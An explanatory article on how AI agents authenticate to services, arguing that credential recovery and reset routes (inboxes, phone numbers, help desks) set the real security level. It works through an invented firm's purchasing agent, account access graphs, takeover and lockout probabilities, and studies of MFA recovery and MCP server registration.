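# Key recovery and reset as the weak point in authenticating AI agents

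## How AI agents prove who they are, and who can replace their credentials

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as calling services or making payments, for a person or organisation, called its principal. Before a service acts on an agent's request, it needs to know which agent sent the request and on whose behalf. The agent shows this by presenting a credential, which is a password, key, token or certificate that proves an identity. The issuer creates credentials and vouches for them. The relying party is the service that checks a credential and decides whether to accept it. One company often fills both roles, as when a wholesaler gives customers keys to its own ordering system.

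Credentials can be lost, leaked or expire, so every identity scheme needs a way to cancel them and issue new ones. Both processes can fail, leading to a takeover, where an attacker gains control of the identity, or a lockout, where the rightful holder permanently loses control of it. Cryptography protects a credential in use but does little to determine who can get a replacement. That depends on web consoles, inboxes, phone numbers and the people who answer support calls.

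Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may do what it asks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a particular request. An agent gets its authority by delegation, when a principal or another agent passes on some of its own authority, so there are two identities to check. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for online login, distinguishes authenticating the agent's software from authenticating the person who delegated to it.

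### A purchasing assistant

As an example, a twelve-person firm that repairs restaurant kitchens uses an AI agent as a purchasing assistant. The assistant runs on a rented cloud server, monitors the stock of spare parts, compares suppliers' prices and places orders of up to €2,000 without asking anyone. One of the firm's owners, the administrator, set it up and manages all the firm's accounts. The assistant has a key for its AI model provider, a key for the cloud account that holds the stock list, a token for the accounting software and a login for each supplier. The firm is invented, but the rules for its main accounts are those published by real providers.

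### What a digital signature proves

The strongest credentials use public-key signatures. The agent's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps and a public key that anyone may have. The software signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key signed exactly that message. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one. To log an agent in, a service sends a random number it has never used before and asks the agent to sign it. The private key never leaves the agent's machine, and an attacker can't reuse a recording of an earlier login because each login requires a signature on a new number.

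The service learns from this only that someone in control of the private key has just answered, not who that is. Either an entry in the service's own records or a certificate links the key to a name. A certificate is an issuer's signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name. Anyone who can change the entry, or persuade the issuer to sign a new statement, can put a different key behind the same name, and signatures made with that key will then be accepted as valid.

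### Four kinds of agent credential

The simplest kind is the static API (application programming interface) key, a long random string that a program sends with each call to another company's service. The assistant's key for its AI model is one. The provider issues it through a web console, and it works until someone disables it. If the provider is Anthropic, any colleague with the Developer role can manage keys, according to Anthropic's *Claude Console Roles and Permissions*. Anthropic's *Creating and managing Workspaces in the Claude Console* shows that creating, disabling or deleting a key takes a few clicks. A static API key is a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that such keys "do not prove identity" and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration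 files and logs.

OAuth is a standard that lets a program use someone's account at another service without learning the password. When the firm connects the assistant to its accounting software, the bookkeeper logs in and approves a list of permissions, and the accounting company issues the assistant an access token. Access tokens usually expire quickly, so the company often adds a much longer-lasting refresh token, which the assistant exchanges for new access tokens. South points out that long tasks may outlast the first access token and so need a refresh token or something similar. Both tokens are commonly bearer tokens. Although the accounting company issues them, anyone who can log in as the bookkeeper can approve the connection again and obtain a new pair.

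A workload certificate identifies a running program, or workload. The main open standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone), and *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes how SPIRE, the software that implements it, decides which programs get certificates. A helper program on each server checks which user account the requesting program runs under, which software image it started from, and which cloud machine it runs on. The program gets a certificate only if the results match entries that the company registered beforehand. The procedure draws on attestation, meaning signed evidence from hardware or a platform about where a key is stored or what software is running. The certificates are short-lived and a program can request another, so nobody has to replace a lost one by hand. The company issues its own certificates, and anyone who can edit the registered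 entries can control which programs receive them.

An agent that uses signed web requests signs each one separately. Otsuka and colleagues describe one format, the WIMSE proof token, from an Internet Engineering Task Force draft. Its signature covers the request's method and address, the time and a single-use number. A thief who copies the token cannot use it without the private key. NIST names a related technique, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, as a defence against many kinds of token theft. The agent's software creates its own key pair, so the issuer only has to record which public key belongs to which agent. On the open web, an agent's operator can publish that record itself at a fixed address on its own domain, in which case anyone who controls the domain can replace the key.

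### What organisations use today

Weaker kinds of credential are common. In September and October 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals and found that 44% used or planned to use static API keys for agents, and 43% usernames and passwords. Its January 2026 survey of another 228, reported in *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), found that 52% of their organisations used workload identities, 43% used shared service accounts and 31% let agents act under a human user's identity, so many evidently did more than one of these. Strata and Aembit, which sell identity products, paid for both surveys and helped write the questions, which is a reason for some caution about the more alarming figures.

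Otsuka and colleagues cite a lower figure: 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run agents on shared API keys. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on the largest and latest survey, in which Postman, a maker of API tools, questioned nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. Its figure is in between, with about a third of companies giving every agent its own identity. About four in ten respondents have not worked out how credentials for agents should work. Among the companies that put the most care into their APIs, 43.2% let agents share ordinary credentials, against 23.0% of those that put in the least, apparently because the careful companies run more agents.

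Two studies tested live servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 such servers on the internet. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools with no credential, 29.00% took a static token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers in its sample were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal business records, including customers' names and addresses. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of the 414 servers it audited, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth, and that some static tokens were predictable or empty. The share without OAuth in the first study was about 70%, from a different and much larger sample.

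### From the assistant's key to the administrator's phone

Suppose the firm rents its server from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The assistant's cloud key belongs to a user entry in the firm's AWS account. Account administrators can create, deactivate and delete the keys of any such user, according to AWS's *How an IAM administrator can manage IAM user access keys*. An intruder who logs in as the administrator can therefore create a new key for the assistant in the console without stealing the existing one.

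The administrator logs in with a password and a second factor, which may be a code from a phone app or a small hardware device. An ordinary user who loses the device has to ask an administrator to deactivate it. In a firm this small, though, the administrator also holds the account owner's login, which AWS calls the root user, and nobody in the firm ranks above the owner, so AWS accepts other evidence. According to AWS's *Troubleshoot issues with the root user*, an owner who has forgotten the password can reset it with access to the registered email inbox. According to AWS's *Recover an MFA protected identity in IAM*, an owner who has lost the second factor can sign in with the password plus proof of control over the registered inbox and phone number. This applies even if the lost device was a hardware security key, the kind that best withstands fake login pages. An owner who cannot reach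 the inbox or the phone has to turn to AWS Support. Under these rules, control of the inbox and the phone number is enough to regain the whole account, and with it the assistant's key.

A recovery route is any channel that can produce a new credential for an identity, such as an inbox, a phone number or a help desk. The inbox and phone number have recovery routes of their own. For an owner who has lost the inbox, AWS suggests restoring the address through the firm's web domain or asking the staff who run the company's email, so anyone who controls the domain can control the inbox. Reset messages for the bookkeeper's login and the supplier accounts probably go to inboxes on the same domain. The mobile carrier controls the phone number, and a clerk there can move the number on which the purchasing assistant's cloud key depends without knowing that the assistant exists.

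AWS recommends registering several second-factor devices, up to eight, so that an owner who loses one can use another. Large companies can also manage many accounts centrally, which lets the individual accounts go without an owner's password that would need recovering, but a firm with a single account can't do this.

### Enrollment, rotation, recovery, reset and revocation

Five different things can happen to a credential, and everyday speech runs several of them together.

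| Event | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Enrollment | The step that ties a first credential to an identity | The administrator creates a cloud key and installs it on the assistant's server |
| Rotation | Replacing a credential while the old one still works and can approve the change | The assistant uses its current key to obtain the next one, then the administrator deletes the old key |
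| Recovery | Getting a new credential after losing the old one, so that something else must approve it | The server's disk fails and takes the key with it; the administrator's login approves a new key |
| Reset | An issuer or support channel replaces a credential on request or by force | AWS Support removes the second factor from the owner's login after a call |
| Revocation | Declaring a credential invalid before it expires | The administrator deactivates a key that has turned up in public code |

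Rotation and recovery can look alike because both end with a new key. They are especially similar with AWS keys, because AWS displays the secret part of a key only once, at creation. A lost key therefore has to be deleted and replaced, and the firm recovers the assistant's identity rather than the key itself. Each user entry can have two keys at a time, and AWS's instructions for rotation begin with creating the second alongside the first. The owner can use the old credential as evidence during rotation but not during recovery, when the issuer can't easily tell an honest owner who has lost a key from a thief who never had it.

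"Recovery" describes the process from the holder's side and "reset" from the issuer's, so a single support call can be both. An issuer can also reset a credential against the holder's wishes, for example after a leak, or at the request of an impostor.

Agents need their access revoked more often than employees, who mostly lose it when they leave. Surapani and colleagues list several reasons to revoke an agent's access, including the end of a task, a change of model or instructions, the removal of a tool and signs of manipulation. Few organisations seem ready for this. Only 9% of those in the Postman survey have a process for retiring an agent, and a third of those in the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey do not know how often their agents' credentials change.

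### How agents differ from people

Login systems for people rely on something the person is, has or knows, such as a fingerprint, a phone or a password. All of these are tied to one lasting body that nobody can duplicate. Otsuka and colleagues argue that an agent has nothing comparable. An engineer can copy the purchasing assistant's software, memory and key to a second server in minutes, and checking the key will not tell the copies apart. Copying helps the firm handle a busy day, but it also helps a thief impersonate the assistant. Behaviour is not a reliable test either, because the same model can respond differently to the same request, so an odd order may not come from an impostor.

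A person who has lost every password can still prove their identity at a bank with a passport. An AI agent has no face, identity papers or legal standing, and a thief may have copied the file that holds any private fact it could recall. The credential issuer can check only the agent's principal, by confirming that the firm exists and that the caller is its administrator. This is why recovering an agent's credentials so often becomes account recovery for a human, with the usual email and phone checks. Hardware that prevents a private key from being exported gives an agent something closer to physical identification, but only for as long as the machine survives.

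An agent's speed also leaves people less time to notice a theft, which they sometimes do when a strange charge appears on a statement or a phone goes dead. NIST observes that agents can far surpass humans in speed and scale, and a thief with the assistant's supplier logins could place hundreds of €2,000 orders overnight, each within the firm's limit. These orders would be even harder to spot at the 68% of organisations that told the Cloud Security Alliance in January that they could not clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's.

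Recovery is easier for agents than for employees in one respect, because a firm can delete an agent and start again from a saved copy. If the server fails, the administrator starts a fresh copy, gives it new keys, revokes the old ones and loses perhaps an hour. Workload certificates make this routine. Surapani and colleagues favour a stable identity record with short-lived, narrow permissions attached, so that the company can discard the part most likely to leak.

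Starting again works as long as everything the agent has comes from its principal. Suppose instead that the assistant has traded for two years on an online marketplace for parts, under an account tied to its own public key. It has paid 400 invoices on time, which earned it thirty days' credit. It holds a prepaid balance of €6,000, and several suppliers have approved its key for trade prices. A fresh copy with a new key has none of this. The firm could ask each supplier to approve the new key, but the payment record would start from zero. The marketplace also has good reason to distrust newcomers, since an agent that cheated could otherwise escape its bad reputation by generating a new key. If the balance were in a digital wallet that only the old private key controlled, and no issuer could replace the money, losing the key would mean losing the balance.

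The marketplace could let the firm move the record and balance to a new key. It would then have to decide who may request the move and what proof to require, because the firm could not sign the request with the old key and a thief might make the same request.

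## Why the easiest route to a new credential sets the level of security

Any proof the marketplace accepts for moving the assistant's account to a new key is another way into the account. If it accepts a signed letter from the firm, an attacker with a good forgery can take over the account without the old key. IDPro, an association of identity professionals, describes account recovery as an alternative authentication mechanism, and an attacker can choose whichever mechanism looks easiest. This is why people often say that an identity is only as secure as the easiest route to a new credential for it. This is roughly true, but it leaves out how routes combine and what the holder gives up by closing one.

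### The assistant's account as a graph

In 2019 Sven Hammann and other security researchers devised account access graphs to show how routes combine. Hammann, Crabb and colleagues restate the definition in *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (2022). The vertices are accounts, devices and credentials. An arrow from a password to a mailbox means that someone with the password can use it to open the mailbox. Each arrow has a colour. If several arrows of one colour point at an account, a person needs everything at their starting points to open it, whereas arrows of different colours are alternatives. Formally, the graph is a triple (V, E, C) of vertices, arrows and colours, with E ⊆ V × V × C.

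Hammann and colleagues give the example of a mailbox that opens with a password but can also be recovered by text message. The owner's phone shows incoming texts on its lock screen, so a thief who steals the locked phone can read the recovery message and get into the mailbox without knowing the password or the phone's PIN. They say an account has a backdoor, relative to a particular attacker, if that attacker can break in with the help of a recovery method but not through the ordinary login alone. The attackers they consider can intercept texts, learn passwords, guess weak secrets such as answers to security questions, or steal devices. A backdoor into a login that opens other accounts is also a backdoor into those accounts.

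In the purchasing assistant's graph, one arrow runs to its cloud identity from the existing key, and another, in a different colour, runs from the account owner's login, which can create a new key. The arrows into the owner's login, including one from AWS Support, are based on AWS's login and recovery rules. Further back, arrows run from the firm's web domain to the inbox and from the mobile carrier to the phone number.

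Following the arrows backwards gives the smallest sets of things that are enough to act as the assistant:

- the existing cloud key
- the owner's password and second factor
- the inbox and the second factor
- the inbox and the phone number
- a successful appeal to AWS Support

The sets that contain the inbox leave out the password because anyone with access to the inbox can reset it. The inbox and the phone number may be less separate than they look. Hammann and colleagues draw an arrow from an unlocked phone to an open email session on it. A thief may not be able to change the mailbox password from that session, but can read a reset message. If the administrator reads the firm's mail on the phone that receives the verification call, a thief who has that phone unlocked has access to both the inbox and the phone number.

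Few people seem to know how their own accounts connect. Hammann and colleagues mapped the accounts of 20 participants and then interviewed them about the result. The participants were unaware of the connections and underestimated the importance of the accounts and devices that the others depended on. The owners of a twelve-person repair firm, who must also keep track of an agent's keys, are unlikely to do better.

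*Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) applies the graph model to real users' accounts and gives each way of getting in a rough security score. When a login requires several things together, the account gets the highest of their scores, because an attacker must obtain even the hardest one. When any one of them is enough, it gets the lowest. The researchers could not inspect every mailbox that served as a recovery address, so they assumed the worst case and scored them all "low". Any account that can be recovered through an inbox alone therefore scores low, however strong its ordinary login.

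This scoring rule rates an account only by its easiest recovery route. Its weakness is that an account with one poor route gets the same score as an account with five poor ones.

### Takeover and lockout in numbers

Probabilities can tell the two accounts apart. Suppose that any one of n routes is enough to get a working credential, that attackers succeed on route i in a given year with probability pᵢ, and that success on one route has no bearing on success on another. The account survives the year only if every route holds, which happens with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The chance of a takeover is what remains:

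P(takeover) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

For a lockout, let qᵢ be the probability that the rightful holder loses route i. The holder loses the account for good only if every route fails, so:

P(lockout) = ∏ qᵢ

Each additional route to a new credential raises the risk of takeover and lowers the risk of lockout. It multiplies the chance that attackers fail on every route by a number below one, and does the same to the chance that the legitimate holder fails on every route.

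Suppose the marketplace will replace the assistant's key in response to a request through the firm's email, the administrator's phone or the marketplace's own help desk. Using invented figures, suppose the chance that an attacker compromises each one in a year is 0.1% for the key, 1% for the email, 0.5% for the phone and 2% for the help desk. If any one of them is enough, the chance of takeover is 1 − 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.98, or about 3.6%. The help desk accounts for more than half of that, so the easiest route sets a minimum for the risk, and the other routes add to it.

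Better cryptography would hardly help. A key that could never be compromised would lower the overall risk only from 3.56% to 3.47%. Halving the help desk's risk from 2% to 1% would lower the overall risk to 2.6%, a reduction about ten times as large.

The marketplace could instead require two of the three recovery routes. The chance that an attacker gets at least two is the sum of the three pairwise products minus twice the product of all three, which comes to 0.0348%. Adding the risk to the key itself gives about 0.13%, most of which comes from the key. If the phone can also reset the email, an attacker with the phone has two routes. The attacker can then recover the account by compromising either the phone or both the email and the help desk, and the total risk rises to about 0.62%. The risk to the marketplace account more than quadruples because the firm's email provider allows a reset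 by text message, even though the marketplace has changed nothing.

To illustrate the risk of lockout, suppose the firm has a 5% chance each year of losing its key, 1% of losing its inbox and 4% of losing its phone number, and a 10% chance that the help desk cannot or will not confirm its identity. If any one recovery route is enough, the firm is locked out only when it loses the key and all three routes fail, which has a chance of 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.04 × 0.10, or 0.0002%. If the marketplace requires two of the three routes, the firm is locked out when it loses the key and at least two routes fail, which has a chance of about 0.027%.

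| Rule for getting in | Takeover in a year | Lockout in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Key only, no recovery | 0.1% | 5% |
| Key, or any one recovery route | 3.6% | 0.0002% |
| Key, or any two recovery routes | 0.13% | 0.027% |
| Key, or any two, where the phone can also reset the email | 0.62% | 0.022% |
| Key, or all three recovery routes | 0.10% | 0.72% |

On these numbers, a two-of-three rule is almost as safe against thieves as having no recovery, and makes lockouts nearly 190 times rarer. Letting the phone reset the email prevents a few more lockouts but makes takeovers much more common.

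The assumption that the routes fail independently matters much more for some rules than for others. If any one route is enough, the risk lies between 2%, the figure for the worst route, and 3.6%, the sum of all three, even without independence. A rule that requires two of the three proofs gets most of its benefit from their being separate. Someone who takes over the inbox or the phone number could plausibly use it to convince the help desk, since help desks often check callers by sending a message to one of them. In that case the chance of takeover could reach 1.6%, about twelve times the figure under independence.

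The graph can also change after a break-in. An intruder with brief access may register a new phone number and delete the old one, locking the firm out.

*Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* (Radomirović, 2025) relates the two dangers to the same graph, for organisations as well as individuals. Attackers have used some connections to take over accounts and steal cryptocurrency, while people have lost accounts and wallets because other connections were missing. Radomirović adds that the industry shapes these connections when it introduces or removes recovery options. The kitchen firm can choose its email provider, but the marketplace decides whether a phone call is enough to get a new credential.

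### Credentials that leak and credentials that go missing

The takeover and lockout formulas treat theft and loss as separate events affecting separate routes. But either can happen to the same credential, and the best rule depends on which is more likely. Ittay Eyal, who studies cryptocurrency wallets, modeled both together by giving each credential four possible states. A credential is safe if only the rightful holder has it, lost if nobody does, leaked if both the holder and an attacker do, and stolen if only the attacker does. A scenario assigns a state to every credential, so n credentials have 4ⁿ scenarios. An authentication rule succeeds in a scenario if the holder can get in and the attacker cannot.

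*Asynchronous Authentication* (2023) describes Eyal's 2022 analysis as covering rules that are monotonic Boolean functions for small numbers of credentials. Such a rule accepts or rejects a person based on which credentials they present, and presenting an extra credential never changes acceptance to rejection. Maram, Kelkar and Eyal (2022) call mechanisms of this kind one-shot because the decision is immediate.

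An account with two credentials, the assistant's key and the administrator's phone, has 16 possible scenarios, because each credential can be in one of four states. A rule that requires both credentials succeeds in three scenarios, when both are safe or when one is safe and the other has leaked. It fails if the firm loses either. A rule that accepts either credential also succeeds in three, when both are safe or when one is safe and the other is lost, but it fails if either leaks. A rule that ignores the phone succeeds in four, because it works whenever the key is safe. These counts treat all scenarios as equally likely, which they never are, but they show that a second credential can protect against one kind of failure only by creating exposure to another.

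Neither rule that uses both credentials copes with a theft. If a thief has the key and the firm still has the phone, the system should accept the phone alone and refuse the key alone, and it should do the reverse if the thief has the phone and the firm has the key. No one-shot rule can do both, because its decision depends only on which credentials are presented, not on who presents them.

*Interactive Multi-Credential Authentication* (2024), the later paper by the same researchers, examines mechanisms that exchange several messages before deciding. For example, a bank might email a customer about an outgoing payment and allow some time to abort it. A mechanism's profile is the set of scenarios in which it succeeds, and one mechanism ranks above another if its profile contains all of the other's scenarios and at least one more. The researchers prove a limit on the size of a profile and identify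 three new types of mechanism that are maximally secure, meaning that no other mechanism ranks above them.

The two-credential account shows why interaction helps but cannot solve every case. Suppose the marketplace accepts a claim made with the phone alone but gives anyone with the key a week to object, and lets a person with both credentials overrule a person with one. The rule succeeds whenever the firm's credentials outrank the thief's. This happens in six scenarios, including the loss or leak of either credential and the theft of the phone, but not the theft of the key.

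No mechanism can succeed in more than six of the 16 scenarios. In four of them the firm and the thief have exactly the same credentials, so no mechanism can tell them apart. The other 12 form six mirrored pairs, in which the firm and the thief swap what they have, and a mechanism that favours the right party in one scenario must favour the wrong party in its mirror image. The same count gives a limit of (4ⁿ − 2ⁿ)/2 for n credentials. With three credentials that is 28 of 64 scenarios, whereas a one-shot rule can succeed in at most 16.

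Interaction works only if the warning arrives in time. Maram and colleagues propose "sticky" security notifications, among other improvements, which matter because an intruder who controls the inbox could otherwise delete the warning. Their analysis also assumes a known limit on how long a message takes to reach the holder, but *Asynchronous Authentication* argues that there is often no such limit. Once messages can take arbitrarily long, every mechanism is dominated by some one-shot Boolean rule, so the extra rounds gain nothing. An agent that still has its key can answer a warning at any hour, but if it has lost the key, only the firm's people can object, and they may be on holiday.

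*Asynchronous Authentication* gives an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal one-shot rule when a designer can estimate how often each credential leaks or goes missing. It also reports the surprising result that including easily lost credentials improves the security of cryptocurrency wallets by orders of magnitude if the rule properly accounts for how often they are lost. A credential that is hard to steal is useful even if its owner often loses it, provided that something else can take its place.

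Security questions give an attacker a fair chance of getting in and do little to prevent lockouts. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (Amft, Krause and colleagues, 2023) cites older experiments in which acquaintances guessed the answers in 17% of attempts, and a survey in which 40% of people could not remember their own answers when they needed them.

### How websites handled a lost second factor

In practice, access to a user's email inbox is often enough to get a new credential. Amft and colleagues studied what happens when people lose their second factor on websites that use multi-factor authentication (MFA), where a login needs something besides a password. They first read the help pages of 1,303 such sites. The most common recovery methods were messaging the support team (37.68% of sites) and using backup codes that the user had saved earlier (34.61%). About a quarter of the sites published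 nothing about recovery. Hardware security keys served as a second factor on 179 sites, but no site offered them for recovery.

The team then tested 71 sites directly. In August and September 2022 they opened free accounts, switched on the first MFA method each site offered, and waited a week. They tried to get back in without the second factor or any saved backup codes. Where a site had no automatic procedure, they wrote to support staff and said they had lost a backpack containing a phone and wallet.

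They regained 37 of the 71 accounts (52.11%) and lost 30, and four sites never replied. In 26 of the 37 successful cases, access to the associated email inbox was enough. Six of the 71 accounts had used email as the second factor from the start, so their second factor was never lost. That leaves 20 of the other 65 accounts where the inbox replaced a phone app, a text message or a hardware key. If the inbox can also reset the password, the second factor gives no protection against anyone who controls the inbox.

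Some of the decisions were close to arbitrary. Four sites restored access immediately, without further questions. Ten sites let the researchers in because they knew details such as the organisation's name or the date the account was created, many of which an outsider could guess or find in the inbox. Some support teams handed back a barely used account because they thought it was safe to do so, while others refused because they thought losing it did no harm. Two business services asked the account's owner to approve the reset, but the account had only one user, so the request went to the same inbox and the researchers approved it themselves. The kitchen firm would be in the same position, because its administrator is also the account owner.

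Other sites were strict. Ten refused to restore access without the original factor or the backup, and 13 asked for identity documents or bank records, which the researchers declined to send. Three imposed a waiting period of 3 to 14 days and sent repeated warnings to the registered inbox, which is a simple version of the interactive mechanisms that Maram and colleagues analyse. Only 16 of the 71 sites had warned plainly during setup that losing the second factor could mean losing the account.

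The test is weaker evidence about attackers than its headline figure suggests. The researchers were honest account holders with access to the right inbox, and their accounts were new and nearly empty. A site might be more careful with a busy account that held money. The refusals left 30 of the 71 accounts lost, or 42%, far above the invented 10% chance that the marketplace's help desk would fail an honest caller. Using 42% instead raises the yearly lockout risk under the rule of two in three from 0.027% to about 0.1%. Some of those accounts were lost because the researchers refused to show documents, which a real owner might have sent.

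Amft and colleagues also cite a study in which Gerlitz and others recovered about half of their test accounts and found no agreed best practice. Both studies are about three years old, and sites may have tightened their procedures since. Newer work has moved towards checking the recovery request itself. *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (2024) looks at risk-based recovery, in which a site asks for more proof when the circumstances of a request look unusual.

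### Breach counts for 2026

One objection to focusing so much on recovery is that attackers mostly get in by other means. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's yearly study of data breaches, covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Excluding breaches caused by errors or insiders' misuse, 31% began with attackers exploiting a software flaw. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on incident investigations by Google's security consultancy during 2025, reports that attackers got in through software flaws in 32% of the cases where investigators could identify the way in.

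| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Stolen or abused credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |
| Phishing by email (Verizon includes texts) | 16% | 6% | 15% |
| Live deception, mostly by voice | 6% | 11% | 23% |
| Compromise of a supplier | not a category | 5% | 17% |

Stealing tokens is also a serious alternative to exploiting resets. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a post summarising Mandiant's findings, describes attackers who collect long-lived OAuth tokens and session cookies, or who break into software suppliers, steal the keys stored there and use them to get into customers' systems. An agent that connects to a dozen services stores this kind of credential, and an attacker who copies one doesn't need to request a replacement.

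For agents, the figure of 0.1% for the key may be far too low. It would suit a key that never leaves protected hardware. Suppose the assistant's key sits in a configuration file on a poorly maintained server and has a 5% chance of theft each year, another invented number. The chance of takeover is then 8.3% if any one recovery route is enough, and 5.0% if two of the three are required. With the 0.1% figure, the same requirement cut the risk from 3.6% to 0.13%. The key is now the easiest way in and sets the level of security, so the firm should protect the server before it worries about the marketplace's help desk.

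Breach counts don't show how common fraudulent resets are, because neither Verizon nor Mandiant has a category for them. A reset can be counted as live deception if investigators learn of the phone call, or as stolen credentials if they find only a login that looks valid. Mandiant's voice phishing cases include a group that posed as employees and asked help desks for new passwords and changes to MFA settings, but also a group that talked employees into approving a malicious application, which involves no reset. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that IBM's study of 602 breached organisations attributes 13% of attacks to social engineering such as impersonating help-desk staff. That example is the reverse of a fraudulent reset request, in which the caller poses as an employee to deceive the help desk.

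Both counts also record only the first step of a break-in. Verizon found that credential abuse was the first known action in 13% of breaches but occurred at some point in 39%. The 13% figure is down from 22% a year earlier, partly because Verizon now counts pretexting (deceiving someone with an invented story, often by phone) separately. Without that change, it would have been 16%. Verizon has also started to collect data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns, which may raise the share of breaches attributed to software flaws, since one flaw can expose hundreds of companies at once.

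The shares also don't measure the pᵢ in the takeover formula. They describe how past breaches divide among routes, across very different kinds of organisations. Estimating the risk of a particular help desk would take the number of resets it granted to impostors and the number of accounts it serves. The shares are more useful for ranking routes within a group of similar cases. The assistant runs on a rented server, so it most resembles Mandiant's cloud cases, where live deception by voice ranks first among the named routes and software flaws rank last.

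The routes also differ in the damage they allow. A thief who copies the assistant's key can place orders until the administrator notices and deactivates it, but the firm keeps control of the account. A thief who goes through recovery and reaches the owner's login can create keys for every agent the firm runs, revoke the firm's own keys, and change the inbox and phone number the firm would use to get the account back. Mandiant reports that ransomware groups took a similar approach in 2025, when they began systematically attacking backups and identity services so that victims could not restore their systems without paying. A recovery route can therefore do the most damage even if it accounts for a small share of break-ins.

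## Enrollment: issuing an agent's first credential

An issuer that replaces a lost credential has to decide who should get the new one, and it usually relies on the evidence it accepted the first time. Its choices at enrollment therefore affect an agent's security long after the agent starts work.

Enrollment is circular because a service requires proof of identity before it issues a credential, but a newly started agent has nothing to prove its identity with. Engineers call this the bootstrapping problem, and Surapani and colleagues call it the bootstrap paradox. A temporary starter credential only moves the problem, because someone still has to decide which program should receive it. Under every method, the issuer relies on something other than the agent's own proof, such as a person who copies a file, the company that rents out the server, or the fact that nobody else has claimed the name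 yet. An attacker who can corrupt whatever the issuer relies on can enroll as the agent.

### Secrets placed by hand

In the simplest method, a person puts the credential where the agent can read it. The kitchen firm's administrator creates a cloud key in the AWS console and pastes it into a file on the purchasing assistant's server. AWS checks that the administrator is allowed to create keys, and later that each request comes from someone who has the key. It doesn't check that the key reached the assistant, and it can't detect a copy that the administrator left in an email.

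The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) explains why this method is so common. Identity teams report getting days rather than months to connect agents to company systems, and reusing API keys is the quickest way to do it. The foundation's members have also seen production systems that keep tokens with four-month lifetimes for agents. Even a careful firm can't always avoid placing a key by hand. According to the response, most AI model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required API keys for direct access in March 2026.

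*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol for checking what people and agents may do. It requires a long-lived starter secret to be cryptographically tied to the registered program, so that a copy is useless elsewhere. This helps against theft, but the issuer still needs a trustworthy way to learn which program to register.

### One-time tokens

A one-time token leaves thieves less time to use it. SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE* describes one such token, the join token, for SPIRE, software that issues certificates to running programs. SPIRE's certificate server generates the token, and an administrator supplies it to a new machine at startup. The machine presents the token to the server, which validates it and issues a certificate that renews itself for as long as the machine and server stay in contact. The token stops working immediately after use.

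The server checks only possession of the token, so a thief who presents it first gets the certificate. The real machine's attempt then fails, which is a sign of the theft that a copied API key would not give, since the key keeps working for both parties. But an administrator in a hurry may take the failure for a glitch and generate another token, which leaves both machines enrolled. *Provable Authority* requires issuers to deliver such tokens through a channel that has already authenticated the right program, such as the cloud provider's own identity system, so that channel does most of the authentication.

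### Open self-registration

Neither method suits a service that wants strangers' agents to connect. If a parts supplier offers its catalogue through an MCP server, its customers may connect from desktop applications, code editors, command-line tools or cloud agents. Zhou and colleagues point out that registering each one by hand scales poorly. An OAuth extension called dynamic client registration lets a program enroll itself. The program sends its details, including a callback address where the service should later return a user's approval, and the service replies with an identifier without anyone reviewing the request. Of the 2,428 MCP servers with OAuth that the team found, 1,118 advertised this feature.

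The service can confirm only that somebody sent a well-formed request. South warns that this lets anyone register anonymous programs in bulk, with no accountable party behind them.

Registering a program does not give it access to anyone's account, because a user still has to log in and approve the connection. But an attacker can register a program with a callback address they control and then lure a user to the service's genuine login page. If the user approves, the service sends the attacker a code that can be exchanged for an access token. MCP requires a safeguard called PKCE, which lets only the program that started a login redeem its code. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that PKCE does not authenticate the program itself. It gives no protection here, because the attacker's program started the login.

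Zhou and colleagues found registration flaws in 96.6% of the 119 servers they tested. They had started with 1,118 servers and removed duplicates, broken servers and 316 behind strict company access controls, so the sample probably leaves out many of the better-protected ones. They confirmed that servers accepted bad requests but did not carry out attacks on real users. Open registration is also more or less meant to accept any callback address from a stranger, so the 96.6% figure reflects that design as much as careless programming.

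In the November 2025 version of MCP, the preferred way for a program to identify itself is by a web address it controls, where it publishes a description of itself. Dynamic registration remains mainly for older software. An attacker can still set up a new address but can't use a well-known application's address without taking over its website. South objects that this identifies only the application, such as Anthropic's Claude Desktop. Every customer who uses Claude Desktop would present the same address, so the supplier could not tell the kitchen firm's agent from a competitor's.

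### Trust on first use

A service can also accept the first party to claim a name, remember its key, and reject anyone who later claims the same name with a different key. Engineers call this trust on first use. The online marketplace where the purchasing assistant trades could work this way, letting any agent open an account with its own public key. If an impostor claimed the firm's name first, the marketplace would from then on accept the impostor's key and reject the firm's.

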